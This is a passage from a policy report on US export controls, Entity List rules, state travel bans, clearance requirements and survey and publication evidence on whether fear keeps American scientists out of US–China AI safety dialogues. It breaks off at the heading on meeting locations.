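The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive technology, and unlisted technology can usually go to an ordinary Chinese university without a licence. The regulations don't cover published information, with a narrow exception for encryption software. They also don't cover the results of fundamental research that the researcher intends to publish, and BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* state that this holds even if no journal accepts the paper. But Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory,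 warns its staff that research loses this exemption if the researcher accepts limits on publication or on who may join the project.

These exclusions help a professor more than an engineer at an AI company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), information counts as published when someone who intends to make it public submits it to co-authors, journal reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research or the organisers of open conferences. A closed dialogue is not an open conference, but a professor there can still give Chinese scientists a draft that she means to publish. An engineer who describes an internal test at the same dialogue can't rely on the exclusion if the company plans to keep the test secret.

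A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, so a careless answer over dinner could in principle lead to a penalty. The best-known prosecution of a professor came under the State Department's separate rules for military technology. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth of the University of Tennessee, who had worked on Air Force research for drones, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Roth had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student use restricted data, and had taken restricted documents on a trip to China. No prosecution over remarks at an AI dialogue is publicly known.

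### What participants can talk about

| Topic | Usual position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers and evaluations | Free | Published information is outside the regulations |
| Definitions, red lines and policy proposals | Free | They are not technology |
| A professor's unpublished results | Usually free | She must intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions |
| A company's unpublished test method | Doubtful | It depends on what the method reveals and who hears it |
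| Questions and answers from tests of weapons or hacking skills | Doubtful, sometimes controlled | The answers may be controlled technology |
| Advanced chip designs and manufacturing processes | Controlled | They are on the Commerce Department's control list |
| Restricted military data | Controlled | The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals |

The first two rows cover most of what the known dialogues have published, such as the Brookings glossary and the red lines signed in Beijing.

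It is harder to judge whether Americans can discuss test methods, because a good safety test may contain dangerous knowledge. To find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, testers need hard questions and correct answers. Just Security's article points out that such a test, or a test of hacking skills, could release controlled information to whoever runs it. An American can safely tell a Chinese colleague that a model failed the test, but reading out the model's best answers may not be safe.

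Much routine technical conversation falls between those two, such as how often a model detected that it was being tested, or which kind of extra training stopped it from giving deceptive answers. Little of this resembles anything on the control list. But the rules long predate modern AI, and lawyers disagree about how much they cover. The law firm Buchalter (2026) warns employers that even "certain AI model training parameters" may need government authorisation before a foreign employee sees them. A company researcher also owes her employer confidentiality, and prosecutors can charge theft of trade secrets even if the information needed no export licence.

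### Model weights and access to models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list. The control covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations and exempted those whose weights were already widely available, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration never enforced it. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the control, on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed the entry for model weights.

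As of early December 2026, the control list has no entry specifically for AI model weights. But secret weights are probably still subject to the general regulations, so giving them to a blacklisted institute would need a licence. BIS can also restrict a particular company's models by letter, without warning and without changing the list.

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter did not specify the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts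 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The order matters to dialogues because participants like to show each other things. For example, an American in Shanghai might let a Chinese colleague type questions to an American model on a laptop. For years BIS held that using software remotely was not an export if the foreign user couldn't download it and received no code or controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the June letter novel because it treated access itself as an export. The firm also notes that a bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have that power.

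The older view still mostly holds. The November rule restricts remote access to computing power for companies based in China only above a threshold equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than a laptop demonstration would use. What the model shows on the screen, and whether the AI company allows people in China to use it, are bigger concerns for the demonstrator.

### When the partner is on the Entity List

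The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory, was a partner in the March 2024 session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A year later the Commerce Department added it and 79 other organisations to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) announced the additions.

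BAAI objected within days and asked to be removed from the list, calling AI "a shared resource for humanity", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025). Removal is hard because a committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). No removal is publicly known, so an American invited to meet BAAI in December 2026 should assume that it is still listed.

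For an ordinary Chinese university, the need for a licence depends mainly on whether the technology is on the control list. For a listed body such as BAAI, the licence requirement normally covers everything subject to the regulations, however mundane. In 2024, an American company could have given BAAI unpublished but harmless testing software without a licence. Today it would need one and would probably not get it.

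People may still talk to BAAI while it is on the Entity List. Published papers and opinions about policy are not subject to the regulations, so sharing them with BAAI does not require a licence. An American may attend a meeting with BAAI's director, argue about red lines and sign a joint statement with him. The Entity List is different from the Treasury's main sanctions list, which bars Americans from nearly all dealings with the people and organisations on it.

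Despite the similar names, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance are separate bodies from BAAI, and a listing covers only the organisation it names. A September 2025 rule would extend the restrictions to companies that listed bodies own by half or more, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

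A partner's legal status can also change between the invitation and the trip. In January 2025 BIS listed several companies belonging to Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that had signed international safety commitments in Seoul the previous May. In autumn 2026 there was talk of listing more Chinese developers over claims that they had copied the abilities of American models. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that this had not happened by mid-October.

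### Huawei and the peer reviewers

Institutions often restrict contact with listed bodies more than the law requires. For example, after the Commerce Department listed Huawei in May 2019, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American society that publishes many of the world's engineering journals, told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers. Huawei employees could still be members, attend conferences and submit papers. IEEE's lawyers were worried about manuscripts under review because they contain unpublished technical information.

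Chinese scientists were furious. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from the boards of two IEEE journals, and China's main computing society suspended some of its cooperation. IEEE asked the Commerce Department what the rules required. On 2 June, within days of the story becoming public, IEEE announced that Huawei employees could again review and edit papers.

IEEE's ban was probably unnecessary from the start. The regulations then in force already treated a manuscript as published once an author had submitted it for publication to "domestic or foreign" reviewers. IEEE's caution is still understandable, because the listing was new and the penalties for a mistake were severe. A large society could get an answer from Washington in days, but a non-profit with five employees might cancel a planned workshop with BAAI.

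BIS has since tried to reduce this kind of over-caution in international standards work. After complaints that American companies were staying out of meetings where Huawei was present, it allowed them in 2020 to share certain less sensitive technology with Huawei for setting standards. It extended this permission to other listed bodies in 2022. Americans and Chinese who want to agree on common safety tests might be able to use it, but only in a recognised standards process, and a private dialogue usually isn't one.

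University guidance is often stricter than the regulations. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff that the fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover research outside the United States or collaborations with listed parties. The Commerce Department's rule contains neither limit, although the State Department's rule for military technology does require the research to take place at an American institution. A compliance officer writing one page for thousands of employees will naturally choose the safer wording. Few officers get into trouble for preventing a meeting, and their incentive to say no has grown because the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation are both pressing universities over listed partners.

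### Senator Hawley's bill

One bill would have turned much of this caution into law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act on 29 January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model. His office's summary, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, describes bans on trading AI technology with China, on investing in Chinese AI, and on American companies doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies.

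The bill would also have barred universities and individual researchers from knowingly conducting AI research "for, in, or with" Chinese entities of concern, or passing them related research information, according to PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. Press reports at the time gave the maximum penalties as 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual, and a $100 million fine for a company.

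The bill would not obviously have outlawed meetings confined to policy, since these are not research. Its ban on sharing research information is more worrying, because a scientist who explained her latest safety results to a Chinese laboratory might have broken it. A joint paper on how to detect deception by AI systems almost certainly would have broken it if the co-author's institution counted as an entity of concern. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, objected that the bill risked damaging the American technical lead it was meant to protect.

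The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and got no further, according to *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, a page on the tracker PolicySoup. It will lapse in January unless Congress acts on it first. Joint AI research with China remains legal, subject to the export and funding rules.

### Texas, Florida and public universities

Some states have gone further than Congress. In November 2024, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered state agencies and public universities to bar their employees from traveling for work to countries the federal government designates as foreign adversaries, including China. Employees must report personal trips to those countries. The order also bans gifts from entities associated with them.

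A 2021 Florida law requires the state's larger research universities to approve employees' work travel abroad in advance and to monitor it. A 2023 law bars the state's public universities and colleges from making agreements with universities in China and six other countries without permission from a state board. Employees acting in their official capacity may not accept gifts from those foreign universities.

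These rules would have affected the professor who went to Shanghai more than any federal law. At a Texas university, she could not have made the trip for work, even if an American foundation had paid. At a Florida university, she would have needed approval before leaving, and the $4,000 from her Chinese hosts would probably have counted as a forbidden gift.

Neither state's rules bind think-tank staff, and the Texas order does not cover professors at private universities such as Rice, in Houston. The Texas travel ban also depends on the destination, so a professor it covers could still meet the same Chinese scientists in London. That is odd if the ban is meant to limit what she tells them, but makes more sense if it is meant to protect her and her devices from risks in China.

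### Security clearances and work laptops

Under a federal directive in force since 2017, clearance holders must submit their itinerary and get approval before unofficial foreign travel, wherever they live. They must also report any contact with someone they know or suspect to be working for a foreign intelligence service, and any continuing relationship with a foreigner that involves affection or personal obligation. A handshake at a conference doesn't count as such a relationship, but a retired official's relationship with a Chinese counterpart might if they have met twice a year since 2019 and the counterpart asks about the official's children.

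An agency can accept that a retired general reported their ties to China and did everything else correctly, and still decide that those ties are a security concern. Failing to report them is worse because it also raises doubts about the general's honesty.

Similar checks may spread to AI companies. Just Security's article recommends that laboratories vet foreign employees according to how much sensitive material they can reach. One of its models is a State Department rule under which employers look for regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals. A Chinese engineer in San Francisco who joined every round of a dialogue would build up a record of both. The article recommends basing access on conduct rather than nationality, which is fairer, but this engineer could still lose access for attending safety meetings.

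Many universities and companies also tell staff to leave their usual laptops and phones at home and borrow clean ones for China, mainly because someone there might search or copy the device. Taking a controlled file across the border can also count as an export, even if nobody opens it. BIS allows travellers to carry some technology on work equipment that stays under their control, but a participant may not remember everything in ten years of e-mail.

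### Exit bans

Americans who travel to China also risk an exit ban, which Chinese authorities can use to stop a person from leaving the country, sometimes for months or years. In November 2024 the State Department lowered its travel warning for mainland China to the second of four levels, but still advised caution because of arbitrary enforcement of local laws, including exit bans. The department says the authorities have used the bans to make people cooperate with investigations, press relatives abroad to return, settle business disputes and gain leverage over foreign governments. Most Americans under a ban find out about it only when they try to leave.

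Two cases became public in July 2025. One involved a Wells Fargo banker, whom the Chinese foreign ministry linked to a criminal case. The other involved a US Patent and Trademark Office employee who had gone to China to see family and had reportedly left his government job off his visa application. That reported omission is relevant to former officials who join dialogues.

Both were Americans of Chinese origin, and people with relatives or old business in China probably face the greatest risk. The risk to other short-term visitors seems small. Even Steven Kelly, the retired FBI agent, planned to return within months of his spring trip. There is no publicly known case of an exit ban on an American who went to China for an AI dialogue.

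## Evidence on whether scientists stay away

People who say that fear keeps American scientists out of AI dialogues usually mean either that scientists turn down lawful invitations to Beijing after hearing about colleagues who lost grants or went on trial over their Chinese ties, or that universities refuse to let willing scientists go. Both are plausible, but it is hard to find out how often either happens because researchers have studied how scientists publish papers and win grants, not how they respond to invitations.

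### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be an organiser's record of every invitation and reply, but no organiser is known to have published one. Such a record would allow a comparison between professors who hold federal grants and think-tank staff who don't. If research security rules put people off, the professors should refuse more often, and more of them should refuse after a well-publicised attack, such as the one on Senator Sanders's panel. If they are worried about travelling to China, more should accept when the same group meets in London.

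Researchers can't compare attendance before and after the crackdown, because the NIH inquiries and the China Initiative both began in 2018 and the longest-running AI dialogue started in October 2019. Every scientist invited to it could already have read about the investigations.

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear punishment or accusation, but some collaborations end for other reasons. A scientist who drops a second salary she was hiding has responded as the government intended. A professor at a Texas public university who is barred from traveling to China for work is obeying a rule by staying home, whether or not she is afraid.

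### What Chinese-origin scientists say

The most widely quoted figures come from a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), an early version of a paper published in a leading journal in 2023, reported that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. About 65% worried about collaborating with China, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

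These numbers are probably too high. Xie and colleagues ran the survey online for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigns on the issue, and had no list of all Chinese-origin scientists to sample from at random. Frightened scientists had more reason to answer, and some may have exaggerated to make a point. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both problems would inflate the results. They also note that two similar surveys found much the same, but this is weak support if those surveys attracted the same kind of respondent.

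The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, when Charles Lieber's conviction and the dismissal of the case against Gang Chen were in the news. Fear may have eased since then, or the newer disclosure and funding rules may have increased it.

When Xie and colleagues asked respondents why they felt unsafe, 67% cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence. Ending the investigations entirely would still have left many of these scientists uneasy.

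The most useful answers for AI dialogues came from the 445 respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants. Of these, 84% feared legal liability if they made a mistake on a form, and 66% worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. A scientist who fears liability for a mistake on a form can give up her Chinese contacts, which would take her out of a dialogue, or she can keep them and give up federal money, which would not.

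Far fewer people act on such fears than report them. Although 61% had thought about leaving the country, Xie and colleagues write that the number who have returned to China is very small relative to the whole group. They also tracked scientists' moves using the affiliations on 2.3 million papers, and found that returns to China had risen steadily for years before 2018 and then rose faster in most fields.

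*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) describes another survey, in which Lee and Li asked 1,949 researchers at leading US universities in 2021 about their conduct. Most US scientists who had done research involving China in the previous three years had not ended or suspended a collaboration early, but a sizeable minority (16%) had. The most common reason, which 61% gave, was to distance themselves from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative.

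### What happened to papers and grants

Publication records don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. If the NIH inquiries made no difference, the gap between the two groups should have stayed roughly constant after 2018.

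Relative to the comparison group, scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2% fewer papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and citations to their papers fell by about 10%. The declines were larger in fields that relied more on NIH money or on work with China, as one would expect if the inquiries were responsible.

This evidence still has several limits. Citations could have fallen because the work got worse or because other scientists became less willing to cite it, and Jia and colleagues cannot tell which. The decline began in 2019, so the pandemic did not start it. But papers published that year mostly report research done before the NIH letters, so scientists' refusal to start new projects can hardly explain that year's drop. Universities with publicly known investigations fared no worse than others, perhaps because news of the inquiries frightened scientists everywhere,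 but a nationwide cause such as tighter visas would produce the same pattern.

Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, about half of them of Chinese heritage. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some thought they could lawfully combine these projects with federal grants, but feared that any reporting mistake would bring intense scrutiny, so they felt they had to choose between the two. This is direct evidence of a chilling effect, though from very few people. Two of the 12 had lost their NIH funding for several years because of the inquiries. The publication figures combine the effects of such penalties with the effects of scientists holding back out of fear.

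A newer study covers more fields, including computing. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. After 2018, the China group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group. By the end of 2021, about 8% of the China group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. Those who stopped were concentrated in fields such as engineering, computing and physics.

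Li and colleagues counted the grants that scientists won, not the ones they applied for. Scientists with Chinese ties may have received less grant money because they stopped applying or because agencies turned more of them down. Only the first is deterrence, though the second would give other scientists good reason to be afraid.

Their evidence on research topics comes closer to measuring fear. Scientists in the China group became more likely to move away from their usual subjects, and many did so before they received any new grant, so new funding alone doesn't explain the change. Those who changed subject lost no significant amount of federal funding compared with similar scientists, while those who kept their usual subjects lost more. But changing subject did not help scientists of Asian descent or people in the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology.

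Aghion and colleagues compared Chinese researchers who had worked closely with Americans with those who had worked closely with Europeans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by 6% and its papers in top journals by about 9% from earlier levels. The study cannot separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of the NIH inquiries, which began three months earlier. It also measures how losing American partners affected Chinese researchers, rather than why those partners left. In an earlier paper with a similar design, Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect.

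### Fewer joint papers on AI

For AI, most of the evidence comes from counts of joint papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. In their account, collaboration peaked from 2017 to 2021 and then split into rival networks, a change they attribute largely to politics. Marina Zhang told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that one network now centres on China and the other on the United States. By her count, US–Chinese work on AI peaked in 2019.

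Other researchers find a similar pattern. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a drop in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to fewer papers co-written by Americans and Chinese. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the number of joint US–Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. The counts all show a slowdown, though they differ on when growth ended.

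*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian security think tank ASPI, uses more than 7 million papers on 74 sensitive technologies. American scientists were involved in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and are now involved in slightly over a quarter. ASPI dates the peak in collaboration to 2019 and concludes that Western security policies are working. But its evidence is that the policies and the decline came at about the same time, which doesn't show that the policies caused the decline.

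China's own growth could explain part of the change. Suppose Chinese scientists write 100 papers, 25 of them with Americans, and a few years later write 200, 30 of them with Americans. The American share falls from 25% to 15% even though no one has refused to collaborate. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) makes this case with data on 20 fields. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20, by 17.3 percentage points in psychology but only 2.7 in engineering, although American security officials worry far more about engineering.

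That is a serious objection to any study that relies on falling shares, but it doesn't explain all the evidence. ASPI found that the amount of joint US–Chinese work fell after 2019, not just its share. And if the only change was that Chinese scientists needed foreigners less, they should have worked less with Europeans too. Aghion and colleagues found instead that the average European share of co-authors on Chinese papers kept rising while the American share dropped sharply from 2018. Something specific to the United States was probably involved. It could have been fear of investigation, but also visa restrictions, funding rules or Chinese policy towards America.

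*Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026), a study of the journal *PLOS ONE*, also casts doubt on whether policy suppressed collaboration. It found that collaboration between native and non-native English speakers peaked in 2019, a year after the China Initiative began. This is weak evidence against suppression, because many papers from 2019 report collaborations that began before the programme. The study also suggests that technology may have taken over some of the work that English-speaking co-authors used to do. But it cites Geng, Wu and Chen, who found a substantial fall in US–Chinese co-authorship after the China Initiative.

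Collaboration on AI safety seems to have held up better than these figures might suggest. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner since 2017, and that scientists from the two countries also co-author safety papers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* mentions an earlier analysis by the magazine, which found that American and Chinese researchers had largely continued to collaborate on work for NeurIPS, a major AI conference.

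Joint papers are an imperfect measure of whether scientists are willing to join a dialogue. A paper takes months of work and may involve shared data, students and grants, all of which a scientist may have to explain to a funder. A three-day meeting creates far less paperwork. Someone who has stopped writing papers with Chinese colleagues might still be willing to debate red lines with them, although the meeting could bring her to a senator's attention, which a technical paper rarely would.

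### What AI researchers say about contact with China

Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that "the chilling effect is real" and that people wonder whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. This is some of the most relevant testimony because giving a lecture is much more like joining a dialogue than co-writing a paper is. But Ren was describing other people's worries and did not mention anyone refusing an invitation. Ren also saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, which conflicts with WIRED's analysis.

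An anonymous computer science professor at a leading public university said that everyone "tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". His research is public, but he is careful in his dealings with Chinese colleagues because he fears scrutiny.

Uncertainty about the rules helps to explain this caution. Wagner and Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, argue that the government has told scientists what it will punish but not what it wants them to do. Researchers are therefore "left to guess" and face severe consequences if they guess wrong. A scientist may sensibly refuse an invitation that carries almost no legal risk, because finding out how small the risk is would take too long.

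### When institutions make the decision

Cases in which institutions cut contact, as universities did under the Pentagon's audit, are easier to document. Britta Glennon, who studies international science at the Wharton School, told R&D World that scientists in the United States are bound to become less productive when they lose a partner abroad to a ban on collaboration.

In March 2026, the American foundation that runs the NeurIPS conference published a handbook that linked to a broad US sanctions database, which implied that it would reject papers from any institution listed there. The database includes dozens of Chinese organisations, including AI companies such as Megvii. Four days later the foundation apologised and withdrew the rule. It had meant to refer only to a narrower list of people such as terrorists and drug traffickers, and it blamed the mistake on poor communication with its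 lawyers.

A small organisation misread its legal duties and excluded people it was free to admit, much as the engineering society IEEE had done with reviewers from Huawei. Such mistakes can keep scientists away even when the scientists themselves are not afraid. A university lawyer reviewing an invitation from Tsinghua could make one too. No university is publicly known to have stopped a professor from joining an AI dialogue, though a dean's private refusal would rarely become public.

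### Are AI dialogues short of Americans?

The best-known claim that scientists are staying away comes from a Reuters report by Laurie Chen, published on 13 May 2026, on the eve of President Trump's visit to Beijing. In it, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, said that getting senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI had become "increasingly difficult".

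Ng is well placed to know, because Concordia AI works with Western institutions and has organised safety forums in Shanghai. But this is one person's remark, and in the report Ng gives no numbers or cause and names nobody who refused. "Western" also includes Europeans, whom American grant agencies cannot punish. Ng added that a positive signal from the summit could change matters, which suggests that the political mood was at least part of the problem.

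Events since then fit that reading. The two presidents agreed to start talks on AI, and by September NPR was describing unofficial contacts on the subject as "buzzing". The Center for Strategic and International Studies also runs Track II talks, including a broad economic dialogue that covers AI. But a busy network can still have trouble attracting particular people, and nobody has published figures showing whether attendance rose or fell.

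The established channels have survived. According to China Focus, the Brookings–Tsinghua talks have continued through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of president. China Focus also argues that research cooperation on AI governance has intensified since Trump returned to office. It cites a March 2026 workshop that brought the Safe AI Forum to Fudan University, and a statement on safety research priorities that 88 people from 11 countries signed after a conference in Singapore.

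Some participants have been open about attending. Kelly and colleagues published their account within weeks of coming home, arguing for structured dialogue. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that in July former US officials publicly defended AI safety talks as a source of insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Singer (2026), who convenes Track II meetings for the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that there would never be a good time for US–China diplomacy on AI but that 2026 was a much better time than 2024. People who expected serious trouble for attending would be unlikely to publicize it. But those who publish such accounts are the least frightened, so they don't represent those who stayed home.

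### Refusals and penalties on the public record

No named American is publicly known to have declined to join an AI dialogue, or withdrawn from one, for fear of investigation. This is weak evidence that scientists are not staying away, because a scientist who wants to avoid attention is unlikely to say so publicly, and most people who turn down an invitation say only that they are busy.

Chinese scientists have been more willing to refuse in public. After the NeurIPS dispute, Yuliang Xiu, an assistant professor at Westlake University in Hangzhou, wrote on social media that he had declined to help oversee reviewing for the conference, according to WIRED. He was protesting against the sanctions rule, not expressing fear of his own government.

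None of the best-known prosecutions of people with foreign ties was for attending an AI dialogue. They concerned matters such as undisclosed jobs, work for a foreign government and smuggling. But agencies and employers decide many matters in private, so these cases are not a complete record of what has happened to dialogue participants. A professor whose grant application fails, or a retired official whose clearance lapses, may never learn whether a trip to Beijing was a factor. It would therefore be wrong to tell invitees that nobody has ever suffered for taking part.

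### Other reasons to stay at home

Sometimes the Chinese side stays away. In July 2026 Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress, which observers took as a sign of Beijing's growing caution (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). In the NeurIPS dispute, the China Association for Science and Technology, a large state-backed body, withdrew funding for Chinese scientists who wanted to attend and would not count the conference's 2026 papers as achievements, even after the apology. One scientist told The Wire China that many peers would not submit papers, for fear that people in China would consider it "politically incorrect". Americans have less reason to travel to talks if their Chinese counterparts can't come or can't speak freely.

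Visas probably matter less for dialogues than for laboratories. US restrictions make it harder for Chinese scientists to visit America, but the known AI dialogues mostly take place in China or third countries such as Britain and Switzerland.

Commercial secrecy could easily keep company researchers away even without government pressure. The delegation that Razdan describes arrived as the United States was accusing Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of improperly using Anthropic's models. An American laboratory that thinks Chinese rivals are copying its work has little reason to send an engineer to a closed meeting with them. Commercial secrecy would explain the shortage of people from AI companies better than fear of prosecution does.

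Private foundations pay for most of the American side of these talks, so a change in a foundation's priorities may also reduce the number of trips, for reasons unrelated to China policy. There is little evidence that this has happened, because no major AI dialogue is publicly known to have closed for lack of funds.

Doubts about the value of the talks are a stronger explanation, especially for the senior figures Ng had in mind, who have little free time and might reasonably spend it elsewhere. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that Track II talks can prepare the ground and buy time but "they're not going to solve the giant problems on their own", and that they need some government support on both sides. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), R. David Edelman described the political relationship between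 the two countries as one of the main difficulties facing the Tsinghua talks. China Focus, which is enthusiastic about the dialogues, admits that there is no mechanism for adopting the Brookings glossary into American technical standards.

These explanations can also reinforce each other. A scientist might accept a small risk for a meeting that could change policy but refuse the same risk for one that probably won't. Her fear of the risk and her doubts about the meeting would then both explain why she stayed home, since removing either would have changed her mind.

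### Who takes the seats

Fear might change who attends the talks without changing how many people do. If federally funded Americans dropped out, organisers could replace them with retired officials, who have no laboratories to lose, and scientists at foreign universities, who usually don't depend on American grants. The publicly named participants broadly fit this pattern.

| Dialogue or account | Participants named | Background |
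|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua talks | R. David Edelman, Ryan Hass | Former US officials |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, October 2025 | Eight American delegates | Six from business, consulting, a trade association or the committee; two from universities |
| Kelly and colleagues, April 2026 | Steven Kelly, Mark Beall, Karson Elmgren | Retired FBI agent, former Pentagon official, policy researcher |
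| NPR, September 2026 | Jack Shanahan, Samm Sacks, Scott Kennedy | Retired general, two China specialists |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Shanghai, July 2025 | Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao | Computer scientists based in Canada and China |

None of the Americans in the table appears to run a laboratory on federal grants, except perhaps the two university delegates. But only the National Committee's row comes from a full delegation list. The other rows name people whom journalists and writers mentioned or who wrote about themselves, so prominent and confident people are more likely to appear. Almost any organiser would invite Bengio, who is among the most cited scientists in the world, whether or not American professors took part.

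The imbalance also isn't new. In June 2024 Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, observed that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. Sun knows such talks first-hand, having taken part from the Chinese side. Xu and Sun attribute the imbalance to foreign policy think tanks, which organise many of the meetings and naturally invite people they know, rather than to fear of investigation.

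To show that retired officials are replacing scientists, a researcher would need to compare participant lists from the same dialogue over several years and find that federally funded Americans became rarer while the subject stayed the same. The Brookings and International Dialogues series have run long enough for this comparison, and their organisers know who declined as well as who attended.

The absence of scientists matters even if every delegation is full. Xu and Sun argue that meetings without scientists tend to concentrate on geopolitics and neglect the technical side of AI safety. If the professor who went to Shanghai stopped accepting invitations and a retired general took her place, the American side might have nobody left who could judge whether a proposed safety test would work.

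## How organisers and participants reduce the risk

Organisers decide who pays for the flights, where the group meets, what it discusses and what the public learns afterwards. These decisions affect how much a participant may have to explain later, although no organiser can stop a senator from writing to the Justice Department. Most of the usual precautions reduce the risk of legal trouble more than the risk of political attack.

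### Who pays and who hosts

Participants can avoid some of these risks if an American foundation pays for their travel. If a foundation pays a professor's $4,000 fare to Shanghai, she doesn't have to report the fare as foreign support, and at a Florida university it doesn't count as a forbidden gift. Private money reportedly pays for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. But somebody has to raise that money, and a dialogue that relies on one or two foundations may end when they lose interest.

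Foreign money can cause trouble even if it doesn't come from China. ICNL's *Reforming the Foreign Agents Registration Act to Protect U.S. Nonprofits* (2026) describes a letter in which more than a dozen state attorneys general claimed that over 150 American non-profits should register as foreign agents because they took money from private donors abroad. ICNL objects that such accusations often ignore the law's exemptions. Even so, an American donor would be easier to defend than a foreign one such as Australia's Minderoo Foundation, which reportedly helped fund the Brookings talks.

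American funding protects organisers less than it protects guests. In the Department of Justice's *Request for an Advisory Opinion Pursuant to 28 C.F.R. § 5.2* (2024), officials told an American group to register because its draft agreement to co-host a conference with a foreign institute obliged it to pay for Americans' travel. An organiser could probably lower this risk by choosing its own guests and keeping any obligation to pay for Americans' travel out of its contract with the Chinese partner, though the opinion doesn't guarantee that this would be enough.

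The choice of partner also affects the risk. In August 2026 the Asia Society, an American non-profit, held a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing with the Chinese Communist Party's International Department, according to *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. A Party department can bring officials to the talks, but Representative Moolenaar attacked the Heartland China Association over partners with less direct ties to the Party. A university, even a state one such as Tsinghua, is easier to defend as a partner.

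### Where to meet

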